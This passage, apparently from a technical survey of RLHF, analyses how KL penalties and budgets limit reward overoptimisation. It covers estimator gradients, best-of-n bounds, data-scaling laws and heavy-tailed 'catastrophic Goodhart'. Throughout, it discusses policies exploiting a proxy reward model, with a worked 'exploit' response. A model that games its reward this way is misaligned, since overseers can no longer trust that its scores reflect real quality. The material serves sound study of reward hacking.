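$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r].$$

Rearranging gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

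The optimal policy's KL penalty is never larger than its gain in score over the reference policy. The same holds during training for any policy whose penalised reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. At the optimum, the gain exceeds the penalty by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the score rises by 2.42 and the penalty is 1.67, a difference of 0.75.

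If the reward is bounded, the gain can't exceed the range between the lowest and highest scores, so the KL divergence is at most that range divided by $\beta$. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 20 nats. The probability of any single response can also grow by a factor of at most $e^{\text{range}/\beta}$. With a range of 5 and $\beta = 1$, that factor is 148, so if the reference policy writes a response once in a million times, the trained policy writes it less than once in 6,000 times.

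If the reward is unbounded, the inequality still holds, but it gives no such limit in advance because its right-hand side depends on scores that nobody has seen yet. The only other limit comes from the reference probabilities. In the example, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats, which it reaches when the policy always produces the exploit. For a text of several hundred words, this limit may be hundreds of nats, which is far too high to be useful.

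Even a firm limit on KL divergence does not limit harm. Within a limit of 20 nats, a policy can always give a response that the reference policy would give once in 485 million attempts. How much a policy can raise its score within a given KL divergence depends on how the scores are distributed.

### A price, a budget and an adjustable price

The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the expected reward. The alternative is to maximise the expected reward subject to a limit on the divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le K$. For a fixed reward model, if the limit binds, the best policy has the same tilted form as under the penalty, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $K$.

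A fixed KL penalty and a fixed limit on the KL divergence have different effects when scores are higher than expected. In the three-response example, a penalty coefficient of 1 and a limit of 1.67 nats give the same policy, which produces the exploit 50% of the time. If the exploit's score rises from 5 to 50, the policy trained with the penalty produces it almost 100% of the time, and the KL divergence rises to 4.6 nats. Under the limit, the exploit's share can't exceed 51%, whatever its score. The average score still rises to about 26, because the limit restricts how often the policy produces the exploit but not how much the exploit adds to the score.

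Ziegler and colleagues used something in between. They had found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore picked a target and adjusted $\beta$ after every batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - K_{\text{target}}}{K_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

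The weight on the KL penalty rises when the policy's KL divergence from the original model is above a target and falls when it is below. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive stories and 10 nats for cheerful ones.

An adaptive coefficient can respond to an exploit that a fixed one would allow, but it responds slowly. The formula changes $\beta$ by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes 35 batches, and the policy can overshoot the KL target in the meantime. When the policy is below the target, the controller keeps lowering $\beta$ until the policy reaches it, even if the extra movement is harmful. Under a KL budget, the policy may instead stop short of the limit if moving further gains nothing.

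According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training reasoning models and agents omit the KL penalty. In these recipes a program checks the result, and rewards from such checks are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones.

### PPO's limit on each update

PPO's clipping already restricts how far a batch can move the policy, but the KL penalty serves a different purpose. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty measures movement from the fixed starting model, to counter reward hacking, while clipping measures it from the current policy, to keep training stable.

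A limit that moves along with the policy doesn't hold it anywhere. Suppose that each update finds the best trade-off between the score and $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. One update multiplies every probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the next multiplies it by the same factor again. After $T$ updates the result is

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta},$$

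which is the policy that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of $\beta/T$. In the three-response example, ten cautious updates at $\beta = 5$ end at the policy in the $\beta = 0.5$ column, with the exploit at 98.7%.

PPO's clipping doesn't strictly limit even a single update. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it limits the incentive to change a probability further, not the change itself. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, did set a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that the theory behind TRPO suggested a penalty instead, but that no single $\beta$ worked well across different problems, or even throughout one problem. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed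 penalty 0.72, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. These penalties also measured movement from the previous policy, so the comparison tests the stability of updates, not reward hacking.

Limiting the size of each update can slow the policy's drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues note that the KL divergence between the two grows much more slowly with a well-tuned PPO. In their experiments, this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they say they don't know why.

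He and colleagues argue that using both limits is too restrictive late in training, when the current policy has moved far from the starting model and there is little room to stay close to both. They replace the fixed reference with a blend, $\pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, of the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. Adding this to PPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 81% to 88%, with another language model as the judge. But if training repeats the blended step until the policy stops changing, it arrives at the usual tilted policy with a coefficient of $\alpha\beta$. The blend may well make that policy easier to reach, as He and colleagues also measured more reward at the same KL divergence. But it doesn't remove the exploit from the final policy, and for a given $\beta$ it holds the policy less closely to the starting model.

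### An entropy bonus

Schulman and colleagues also allow for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and so encourages it to explore. The KL penalty contains such a bonus, as splitting its logarithm shows:

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The last term rewards responses that are probable under the reference policy. Without that term, only an entropy bonus remains, and the best policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as if the reference policy gave every possible response equal probability.

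With an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, the exploit's share among the three responses at $\beta = 5$ would be 55% instead of 2.5%, because the bonus doesn't depend on how rare the exploit originally was. The difference is far larger for real language, since almost all possible strings of words are gibberish. An entropy bonus can counteract collapse onto one response, but it doesn't favour fluent text.

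### How training code applies the penalty

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the policy that maximises the stated objective. Whether training heads there depends on how the code applies the penalty.

Because the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ stands for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. The reward model scores only complete responses. As *Back to Basics* (2024) describes, the token that ends the response carries the whole score plus its own charge, and every other token carries only its charge.

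If the policy gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference policy gives it 30%, the log-ratio is 0.69 nats, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.035 points. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference policy does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the score. If the log-ratios add up to 10 nats over a whole response, the total penalty is half a point, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.5.

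This puts the penalty *in the reward*, as is usual in PPO. The code computes the penalty, treats it as a fixed number, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward minus the penalty. GRPO normally puts the penalty *in the loss* instead. The code adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, which training minimises, and differentiates that estimate directly with respect to the model's weights.

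Code can estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses in several ways. With $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta.$$

If the reference policy again gives answers A and B half the time each, and another policy gives A 90% of the time, the true KL divergence is 0.37 nats.

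| | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The averages for $k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct, but the average for $k_2$ is too low. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample when the two policies are close. These properties made $k_3$ look like the best choice for GRPO.

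### Which estimators pull in the right direction

In 2025, several groups showed that a good estimate of the KL divergence can make a bad penalty. Training needs the *gradient* of the KL divergence, meaning how it changes as the weights change. The weights affect it both through the log-ratio of each response and through how often the policy produces that response. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain, differentiating an estimate on responses already sampled accounts only for the former. The correct gradient is

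$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

In the two-answer example, suppose the policy has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of giving A. Training moves this weight against the gradient, so a positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference policy and a negative gradient pushes it further away.

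| Estimator and placement | Gradient in the example | What it is in general |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.198 | The correct gradient |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Zero on average |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.198 | The correct gradient |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.400 | The gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.202 | The correct gradient minus that of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |

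Placing $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that $k_2$ in the loss is equivalent to $k_1$ in the reward, provided that the samples come from the current policy and the whole response counts as one action. Placing $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that way on mathematics, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one without a penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about all three estimators in the loss.

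GRPO's choice, $k_3$ in the loss, does pull the policy back, but towards a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example, the exploit's share becomes 79% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 50% under the intended penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is 89% instead of 99%. The mistake doesn't simply make the penalty weaker or stronger everywhere.

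Liu and colleagues show that $k_3$ in the loss resists too weakly when the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference policy does. The correct pull on a response grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, without limit, while the pull from $k_3$ never exceeds 1. If the policy gives an exploit 99% of the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, the correct pull is 4.6 and the pull from $k_3$ is 0.99, even though the penalty is there to resist this kind of change. In the opposite case, when the policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy often gives, the pull from $k_3$ can become enormous.

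Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$, each placed in the reward and in the loss, by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried. They attribute this to the bias and variance of the gradient, and the negative sign in the two-answer example suggests how the bias could cause it. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its advantage over $k_3$ in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other. Because a program checked the answers, these experiments show which penalties train well but not which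 ones best prevent the policy from exploiting a learned reward model.

The choice between $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient matters less when the policy stays close to the reference policy, because the two directions of KL divergence are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos found little difference between the two methods when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that moved only a short way from its reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress.

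Applying the penalty as a separate loss on each token causes a further error, even with $k_2$. Each token affects which tokens come after it, and therefore their penalties. Reinforcement learning accounts for this effect when the penalties are in the reward, but the per-token loss omits it. In the imitation experiment, including the effect reduced the KL divergence faster.

All of these results assume that the samples come from the current policy. But training often reuses responses from a slightly older policy, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all of these estimators are then biased. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO already reweights old samples to correct for the difference, and that correction also applies to a penalty in the reward. A penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which most code omits.

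## How much score a given KL distance can buy

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. It also limits how much the average score can rise, as long as very high scores are rare enough among the reference policy's responses. If those scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can raise its average score by at most

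$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

| KL budget $K$ | Largest gain in average score | Reference responses that score above the new average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | $1\sigma$ | 16% |
| 2 nats | $2\sigma$ | 2.3% |
| 8 nats | $4\sigma$ | 0.003% |

Because of the square root, twice the gain takes four times the KL divergence.

### The condition on the scores

The bound doesn't need an exact bell curve. Let $\mu$ be the average score of the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The proof needs only that, for every number $t$,

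$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(r - \mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The exponential gives high scores extra weight. At $t = 1$, a response 5 points above the average counts 148 times as much as an average one, so the left-hand side stays small only if such responses are very rare. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives equality. Statisticians call any distribution that meets the condition *sub-Gaussian*. Scores that always lie within a range of width $w$ meet it with $\sigma = w/2$, so $\sigma = 0.5$ works for any reward between 0 and 1. If the scores have heavy tails, the left-hand side can be infinite for every positive $t$, and the bound fails. For this reason, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure than KL divergence.

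### The proof

The penalised objective, as shown earlier, equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, so the objective is at most $\beta \log Z$. Setting $\beta = 1$ and putting any function $f$ in place of the reward gives the *entropy inequality*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

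The last term depends only on the reference policy. Now let $f = t(r - \mu)$ for some positive $t$. For a policy within $K$ nats, the entropy inequality and the condition on the scores give

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu\big) \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so the gain can't exceed the right-hand side's smallest value. With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 2$, the right-hand side is 2.5 at $t = 1$, 2 at $t = 2$ and 2.5 at $t = 4$. In general, its slope, $-K/t^2 + \sigma^2/2$, is zero at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

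The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so a better training algorithm can't beat the bound, as Mroueh (2024) stresses in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The same argument with a negative $t$ shows that the average score can't fall by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ either. Mroueh also covers somewhat fatter tails, between normal and exponential, for which the limit becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K} + cK$, where the constant $c$ depends on the tail.

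If the scores are exactly normal, the best policy reaches the bound. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling it raises its average by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, and substituting this for $K$ in $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ gives $\sigma^2/\beta$, which equals the increase in the average.

These formulas also imply that a small penalty does little to restrain the optimal policy. With $\sigma = 1$, the optimal policy gains 1 point at 0.5 nats when $\beta = 1$, and 4 points at 8 nats when $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0.02$, in the range that worked best for InstructGPT, it would gain 50 points at 1,250 nats. There is no reason to think that a reward model's scores still follow a bell curve 50 standard deviations from the average, so at such a $\beta$ the bound is little help in predicting where training would end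 up if it ran to completion.

### How close best-of-n comes to the limit

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a good test of the bound, because its KL divergence follows the simple formula given earlier. To derive it, replace each response's score by its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single response, all percentiles are equally likely. The best of $n$ responses lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence comes to

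$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the result by comparing best-of-$n$ with keeping only the top $1/n$ of responses, which would give a KL distance of exactly $\log n$ nats. For large $n$, the KL distance for best-of-$n$ is almost 1 nat smaller because best-of-$n$ is less strict. About 37% of the time, none of the $n$ responses is in the top $1/n$.

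The next table compares the bound with the average score of the best of $n$ normal draws. The averages up to $n = 100$ are exact values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the other two come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

| $n$ | KL divergence | Limit on the gain | Gain if scores are normal |
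|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | $1.13\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | $1.92\sigma$ | $1.77\sigma$ |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | $2.69\sigma$ | $2.51\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | $3.44\sigma$ | $3.24\sigma$ |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | $4.47\sigma$ | $4.28\sigma$ |

Best-of-$n$ gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. But going from 1,000 responses to 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did to test their curve, adds only about one standard deviation to the score.

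The formula for the KL divergence is only an upper limit. Many papers had treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave a counterexample with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. However large $n$ is, the most best-of-$n$ can do is always give the better answer, which is 0.69 nats from the reference policy. The formula gives 1.40 nats at $n = 10$ and keeps growing with $n$. It is too high because the derivation above assumes a continuous range of percentiles, while in this example half of all responses share the top score. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. It is therefore accurate for long answers, each of which is very improbable, but poor for one-word answers.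 The limit on the gain in the table still holds, since a smaller KL divergence only lowers it.

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-$n$, but it gains less score per nat. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarisation, it typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible gain different methods achieve, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average score minus the plain average estimates the best policy's gain, and the same samples give an estimate of its KL divergence. Repeating this for many values of $\beta$ estimates the largest possible gain at each divergence, before any training.

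Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied this to a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Best-of-$n$ stayed on or near the limit throughout. The best PPO, GRPO and DPO runs from a wide search over settings fell well short of it at every KL divergence. They don't establish the cause, but suggest that training may use too few responses per prompt. The method can't estimate the limit at large KL divergences, because no weighting of 10,000 samples can be more than 9.2 nats from the unweighted set. The comparison also used the same reward as training, so it measures how efficiently each method raises the score, not whether the answers improved.

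### What the bound means for the true reward

The bound limits the average of any quantity assigned to responses, including the true reward, each with its own $\sigma$. It doesn't guarantee that the true reward or even the proxy reward will rise. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward. For example, starting every answer with an unusual greeting might add several nats of divergence.

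The bound limits harm, but only loosely. If the true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, the bound allows its average to fall by up to $6.3\sigma$ at a KL distance of 20 nats. Within that distance, a policy can always give the worst one-in-485-million response, which lies about $5.9\sigma$ below the average. If the worst responses are much worse than a normal distribution would predict, the average can fall further.

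For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the exact change in the true reward $r^*$ when training uses the proxy reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r^*, \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

The true reward rises only if training tends to increase the probability of good responses the most. In the three-response example, where the exploit's true reward is 0, the covariance at $\beta = 1$ is −0.025, so the true reward falls slightly even though the score rises. The score is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated, so a smaller $\beta$ magnifies any errors in it.

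The bound can guarantee a rise in the true reward if something is known about the reward model's error, $r - r^*$. Suppose the error is also sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, with scale $\sigma_e$. Its average can then grow by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2K}$, so

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sigma_e\sqrt{2K}.$$

With $\sigma_e = 0.6$ and $K = 2$, the average error can grow by at most 1.2 points. A policy that raises the proxy reward by 2 points must therefore raise the true reward by at least 0.8. A policy that uses the same 2 nats to gain only 1 point could lower the true reward by as much as 0.2. Whether the true reward is guaranteed to rise therefore depends on the gain in score per nat as well as the size of the KL budget.

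The value of $\sigma_e$ is hard to determine. People can measure the typical error by checking a sample of the reference policy's responses, but the condition also covers responses too rare to appear in the sample. At $K = 8$, the reference policy may match or beat an optimal policy's average response only once in 30,000 attempts, so a sample of 1,000 gives almost no information about the errors in responses that good.

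Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. This subtracts a term proportional to a KL divergence from the limit on the true reward, so the limit can rise and then fall, much like Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve. The result is consistent with overoptimisation, but it doesn't explain why the overestimate grows, since Mroueh assumes that it does.

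### How the useful budget depends on the amount of data

So far the bound has depended on the policy's distance from the reference policy and not on what the reward model has learned. A reward model trained on ten comparisons has the same limit as one trained on a million, if their scores have the same spread. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one, in which the largest gain in true reward grows roughly like

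$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

Their model treats the task as choosing from a large pool of responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. Someone picks $M$ pairs of responses to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to their rewards. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but must stay within $K$ nats on average. Its gain in true reward is then at most

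$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the bound proved above. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about it. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of the roughly $2pM$ suitable responses in the data. The average maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean, by the same minimisation over $t$ with $\log N$ in place of $K$. The extra 1 covers the case where no compared response is suitable.

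Suppose 1% of responses suit any given prompt. Then 600 comparisons can support a KL distance of 2.6 nats and a gain of $2.3\sigma$. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 8.7 nats and $4.2\sigma$, so 500 times as much data doesn't quite double the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve gains of this kind. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair and rank them. For each prompt, the policy draws up to $e^K$ of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This also works with noisy labels, though the guaranteed gain is smaller. However, comparing every pair covers far fewer responses than the same number of comparisons could. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, only about 8 of the 775 ranked responses suit a prompt, enough to use about 2 nats. The theory therefore leaves the useful budget in this example somewhere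 between 2 and 9 nats.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling $M$ would raise the budget by about 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by ten would raise it by about 2.3. For best-of-$n$, whose KL divergence is about $\log n - 1$, this means increasing $n$ in proportion to $M$.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 user prompts on coding, mathematics and other topics. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any $n$. They repeated this with the exponential weighting $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of best-of-$n$.

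A fitted curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peak scores ($R^2$) when the labels were noiseless, always following the gold model, and 95 to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2%, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80% and $M$ 57%. The first two are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is nearly linear in $\log M$. The square root of $\log M$ did fit significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

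These results are good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish about this fast. They are weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the fits are to the peak gold score, not to the KL divergence at which it peaked. The rule comes from the theory, which doesn't predict a fall in the true reward. In the construction that achieves the gain, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so optimising it beyond the useful budget neither raises nor lowers the true reward. Real overoptimisation requires a reward model with systematic errors, and the theory doesn't cover how quickly such errors grow with KL divergence.

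The theory also greatly simplifies learning. It treats rewards as independent, so learning that one poem is good reveals nothing about a similar poem. But the proxies in the experiment scored responses to new prompts, so they must have learned something general. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalisation, but nobody can measure it directly from a dataset. The experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

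The assumption of normal rewards seems less of a problem. The gold scores had a longer tail on the low side than the high side on four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, but the law still fitted well overall. They have not yet tested the law with human judgements or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

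## When a small KL distance allows a very large score

The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain in average score holds only if very high scores are rare enough among the reference policy's responses. If they are more common, some policies can raise the average score by thousands of points at a KL divergence close to zero. Such a policy almost always responds much as the reference policy would, so its true reward may be no better. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that training brings no benefit however high the score rises, and the policy need not do anything disastrous.

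### Heavy and light tails

Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $x$. The scores are *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Scores are *heavy-tailed* if $\bar F(x)$, the probability that a score exceeds $x$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. They are *light-tailed* if $\bar F(x)$ shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution with $\bar F(x) = x^{-2}$ is heavy-tailed.

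A language model's scores are bounded, but they can still closely follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

### Twenty points for a hundredth of a nat

Suppose $\bar F(x) = x^{-2}$ for scores above 1. The average score is then 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. The responses above 10,000 have an average score of 20,000.

Now take a policy that behaves like the reference policy, except that it produces these extreme responses once in 1,000 attempts. They add about $0.001 \times 20{,}000 = 20$ points to the average score. The KL divergence is

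$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \log \frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105 \text{ nats}.$$

Even with a $\beta$ of 100, the penalty would be only about 1 point. If the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the bound from the previous section limits the change in its average to 0.15 at this distance.

The same change to the policy costs far more when the scores have light tails:

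| Reference scores | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 10 | 50,000 nats |
| Exponential, $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$ | 10 | 10 nats |
| Heavy-tailed, $\bar F(x) = x^{-2}$ | 20 | 0.0105 nats |

Moving a small probability $p$ to responses that score above $s$ raises the mean score by at least about $ps$ points and the KL divergence by roughly $p \log(1/\bar F(s))$ nats. Each point therefore requires about $\log(1/\bar F(s))/s$ nats. For normal scores this is $s/2$, so gaining a point through more extreme scores requires more KL divergence. For exponential scores it stays at about 1. For the heavy-tailed scores it is at most $2 \log(s)/s$, which falls towards zero. Heavy-tailed distributions are exactly those for which $\log(1/\bar F(s))/s$ falls to zero.

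### The four theorems

Theorem 1 concerns distributions of scores. If $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distribution $P$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[x] > M \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) < \varepsilon.$$

The proof generalises the example by giving all scores above a threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. This raises the average by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

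Theorem 2 rules this out when $Q$ is light-tailed. A limit on the KL divergence then also limits the average of $P$, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which generate tokens rather than scores. The proof multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its score. The KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts is therefore the same as the divergence between their distributions of scores. The next-token probabilities of the reweighted texts then define a policy. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF.

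The proxy reward is $r = r^* + \eta$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\eta$ is the error. If $r^*$ is light-tailed and the error makes $r$ heavy-tailed, the three theorems together give a sequence of policies whose average $r$ grows without limit while their KL divergence shrinks to zero. Their average $r^*$ ends up no higher than the reference policy's. This does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

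Theorem 4 gives the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed too but has no upper limit, and $r$ has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy $\pi^*_\beta$ satisfies

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0^+} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*] = \infty.$$

Weakening the penalty then makes the true reward as large as desired. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta} = e^{r^*/\beta}\, e^{\eta/\beta}$. When $r^*$ and $\eta$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $r^*$. So if both factors have finite averages, the true reward rises exactly as much as if the policy had been trained on it directly.

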